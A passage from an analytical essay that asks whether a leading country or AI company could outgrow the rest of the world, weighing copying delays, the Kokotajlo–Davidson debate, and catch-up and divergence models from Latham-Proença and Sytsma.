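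This is the most important recent evidence against the objection, but the companies have not adopted such a policy. If a model never leaves its developer, other American companies can't use it to run their factories either, so the US would lose much of the growth that is supposed to carry it ahead. The developer could recover some of that growth by using the model to design robots and selling only the robots, but buyers could then take the robots apart to copy them.

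## Can followers copy fast enough once growth speeds up?

If a follower copies everything the leader does after a certain delay, that delay is the leader's time lead. The rule for output ratios then gives the leader's advantage over a follower that is otherwise its equal:

| Leader's output doubles every | Ratio of outputs with a six-month delay | Ratio of outputs with a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|
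| Year | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| Three months | 4 | 1.1 |
| Month | 64 | 1.4 |

If a follower is six months behind the leader, the leader's economy is only about 1.4 times as large when output doubles every year. When output doubles every month, the same delay gives the leader more than 98% of their combined output. If the delay has fallen to two weeks by then, the leader is again only about 1.4 times as large. The objection therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as growth does. No economy has ever doubled in a month, so the evidence consists of arguments and models.

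### Copying at human speed

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed in their 2025 exchange about whether followers could copy fast enough. Kokotajlo argued that leaking, spying and reverse engineering go only as fast as the people doing them. If China used AI to make progress at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do today to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it, and the product would be obsolete by then. He concluded that even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

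Davidson didn't see why copying should speed up less than inventing. Someone who copies starts with clues, such as a finished product or a published result, and would have very capable AI to help interpret them. Goods would also move between countries faster in a faster economy.

Kokotajlo then realised that they were picturing different situations. He had imagined superintelligence on one side and only people on the other. He accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, copying might become almost 100 times faster too. But he expected one country to be well ahead, and he thought that AI six months behind the frontier would be far too slow. In *AI 2027*, when AI has made research on better algorithms 100 times faster, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers.

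The fast period in *AI 2027* is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software very quickly without needing more chips. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during such a period might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. He conceded that Germany, using Chinese AI, could plausibly be too slow to copy American products. But the explosion has to end at some point, and Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the robots and factories took many more years, Germany would have time to catch up.

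Kokotajlo agreed that followers could catch up, or nearly, in that scenario, but he expected industry to speed up alongside AI. He thought that by the time a follower had comparable AI, the leader would already have more than half of world output, weighted by usefulness for further growth, and could cut everyone else off. Davidson accepted that a leader could outgrow the world if it had more than half of the world's useful machines within six months of the explosion's end.

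Their main remaining disagreement was about robots. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether the number of machines would be doubling in under three months so soon after the explosion. Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* his "extremely unconfident best guess" on this. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build nanobots within three months at between 5% and 50%.

The concessions weaken both positions. Kokotajlo's point about human speed applies fully only if followers have no strong AI of their own, and they are currently months behind. Davidson's reply works only if industry grows slowly enough that a lag of months doesn't matter.

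How fast a follower catches up also depends on its computing power. In one example, Kokotajlo first imagined Israel six months ahead with only 5% of the world's AI chips, then noticed that the US, with more than ten times as many, would catch up quickly. Because the US also has far more chips than China, an American lead over China should last longer than a Chinese lead over the US.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in years

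Kokotajlo had already relied on leaks being slow in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). It started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. In naval warfare, for instance, a single ship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

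He didn't expect leaks to speed up as much, because people would still work in much the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. A leading project could also run on investors' money for years without selling anything that others might copy. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

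*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, from early 2021, retracts the main argument of the post it reviews. The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project gains ten new ideas a year, a leader with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If every project then starts gaining 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give a lead of less than four months, and the leader needs 300 to stay three years ahead.

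Kokotajlo compared the leader and follower to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the follower stays three seconds behind, just as the time lead stays fixed in Davidson's equation. This holds if each project keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public research, it is as though a strong wind provided 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

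If most progress is public, a follower's delay shrinks roughly as fast as the doubling time, and the leader stays about 1.4 times as large as the follower instead of 64 times. Kokotajlo still thought that leaks would speed up less than research, but he no longer knew whether the difference would be enough to preserve the lead.

The retraction doesn't refute what he said in 2025, because by then he was imagining a country that makes most of the important discoveries itself and keeps them secret. In the retraction, he guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough. He gave no calculation for this figure. AI developers that kept their best models for internal use would raise the share of research kept private.

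### Could one company win the race?

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson asked whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would control nearly all of the world's mental labour. To outgrow the world, it would also need to control more than half of the world's physical capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) before a rival developed comparable AI.

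In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. At that pace, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

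A reader asked why Davidson had used the speed just after AGI, even though the company's AI would keep improving throughout its lead. The reader added that the first doubling could take as long as 2.4 months if the pace of growth itself doubled every three doublings. Davidson revised his essay to say that the relevant moment was just after the software intelligence explosion, when the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

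Davidson also built a simple model. He thought the company's most plausible route was a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that doubled in a month at first and then faster. Growing from $250 billion to over $400 trillion in six months takes between ten and eleven doublings, or one every 17 days on average. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, but he thought its success was more plausible than he had before.

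A country could manage with much slower robot growth than a company, because it starts with more capital. If the US has a quarter of the world's physical capital, in line with its share of output, it would have to triple its stock to match everyone else's. That takes 1.6 doublings, so with a six-month lead, a doubling time of just under four months would be enough, provided that other countries' capital didn't grow in the meantime. But a single company could refuse sales that would help a follower more easily than a country could.

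### A ten-year delay for poor countries

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, calculated what happens if the copying delay stays fixed. The paper sets out the mathematics behind Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder. In the main scenario, AI takes over all the work that people still do in the most advanced economies within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poor countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points ten years later. Once they have received it in full, the delay has made them poorer by a factor of

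e^(boost × delay) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

This result compares two futures for low- and middle-income countries, one with the delay and one without. It doesn't cover rival powers such as China, which Latham-Proença counts among the advanced economies. The ten-year delay is based mainly on the history of the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, which reached the slowest countries six to eight years after the fastest. If China were six months behind the US, then by the same formula it would be only 8% poorer than with no delay.

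The model also gives a reason to expect delays to shrink. Employers automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. In poor countries, machines are more expensive to install and run, and workers are cheaper, so the cost of machines has to fall further before employers switch:

delay = time in which machine costs halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. If costs halved every year, the delay would be 3.3 years, and automation in the advanced economies would also happen three times as fast. If growth still reached 18%, the shorter delay would make poor countries 1.7 times poorer instead of five times.

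Latham-Proença warns against combining very fast automation with a very long delay in copying. This warning supports Davidson's view that copying speeds up along with everything else, but only where cost is the obstacle. Where a country lacks electricity, skilled workers or foreign currency, cheaper machines may not shorten the delay much.

### When the leader pulls away despite copying

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a second RAND study, modelled a leader and a follower that could be rival powers. The technology gap measures how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as neither side is short of hardware, the gaps change each year as follows:

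change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

When λx is negative, copying closes the technology gap, and a negative λz means that the follower also catches up in using AI. The other two terms favour the leader. β captures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ captures how much better AI encourages wider use. Even when both λs are negative, the leader pulls away if

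β × ρ > λx × λz

If both λs are −0.14, each gap would halve in about five years if left alone, and the product of the λs is 0.0196. The follower catches up if β and ρ are both 0.10, because their product, 0.01, is smaller than that. If both are 0.15, their product is 0.0225, which is larger, so the leader pulls away, but the gaps grow by only 1% a year.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so this is even slower than it sounds. A leader that starts 50% richer, with equal gaps in technology and deployment, would be about 64% richer after 20 years and would need more than 240 years to become 100 times richer. With β and ρ at about 0.26, it would become 100 times richer in only 20 years. Divergence in this model can therefore range from a slight widening of the gap to near-total dominance.

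Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years.

| Outcome after 20 years | Share of simulations, depending on the head start and how fast investment responds |
|---|---|
| Gaps close over time | 20–24% |
| Leader is pulling away but is less than 100 times richer | 16–38% |
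| Leader is at least 100 times richer | 39–62% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A hundredfold lead corresponds to Davidson's 99% if the two sides have equal populations.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma let λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value means a lead in AI widens by itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so the choice of range made most of the simulations diverge. Of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its extra income in hardware, and two reached it through the loop between technology and deployment alone. In that loop, the leader usually ran short of hardware before the gap grew that large.

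The ranges also leave out fast copying. Even at −0.30, the follower needs 2.3 years to halve the technology gap. The speed of copying also stays constant throughout each simulation, however fast the economies grow, so the model can't be used to test Davidson's claim that copying would speed up along with growth. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite gap.

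The simulations are more informative about when a follower should act, and they suggest that during an intelligence explosion, waiting until it is clearly losing is usually too late. Sytsma took the cases that led to a hundredfold gap and introduced countermeasures once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package, which restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of cases with one.

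The model includes capital flows between the two sides but no trade, and it doesn't represent how technology gets from one to the other. Sytsma acknowledges that trade in AI services, foreign investment and skilled people moving abroad might help followers in ways the model leaves out. But a follower that could import AI products might also have less reason to develop its own, so the model could either understate or overstate followers' prospects. It also leaves out the case that matters most to Davidson, German factories running American AI.

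### What happens when the leader can't grow any further?

Davidson accepts that even slow followers catch up once the leader's growth levels off. This also happens in one of the futures Latham-Proença considers, where AI's boost to growth eventually fades. Countries that received the boost late keep benefiting after the leaders have slowed down, so the gap closes.

Davidson answers that the leader could claim resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output when large-scale space industry became possible might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after its rivals caught up in technology.

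It is less clear that resources from space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others foresaw that letting it take everything would leave them at its mercy. It could get a larger share if arriving first brought a large advantage, or if it convinced other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves this open. Kokotajlo expects whoever builds the spacecraft to decide who owns what.

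The copying delay would affect how the solar system was divided. A billionfold increase in energy use takes 30 doublings, or two and a half years at one doubling a month. If two otherwise equal powers expanded at that pace, six months apart, until nothing was left to claim, the leader would permanently hold 64 times as much as the follower. If the follower was only two weeks behind, the leader would get about 58% of the total.
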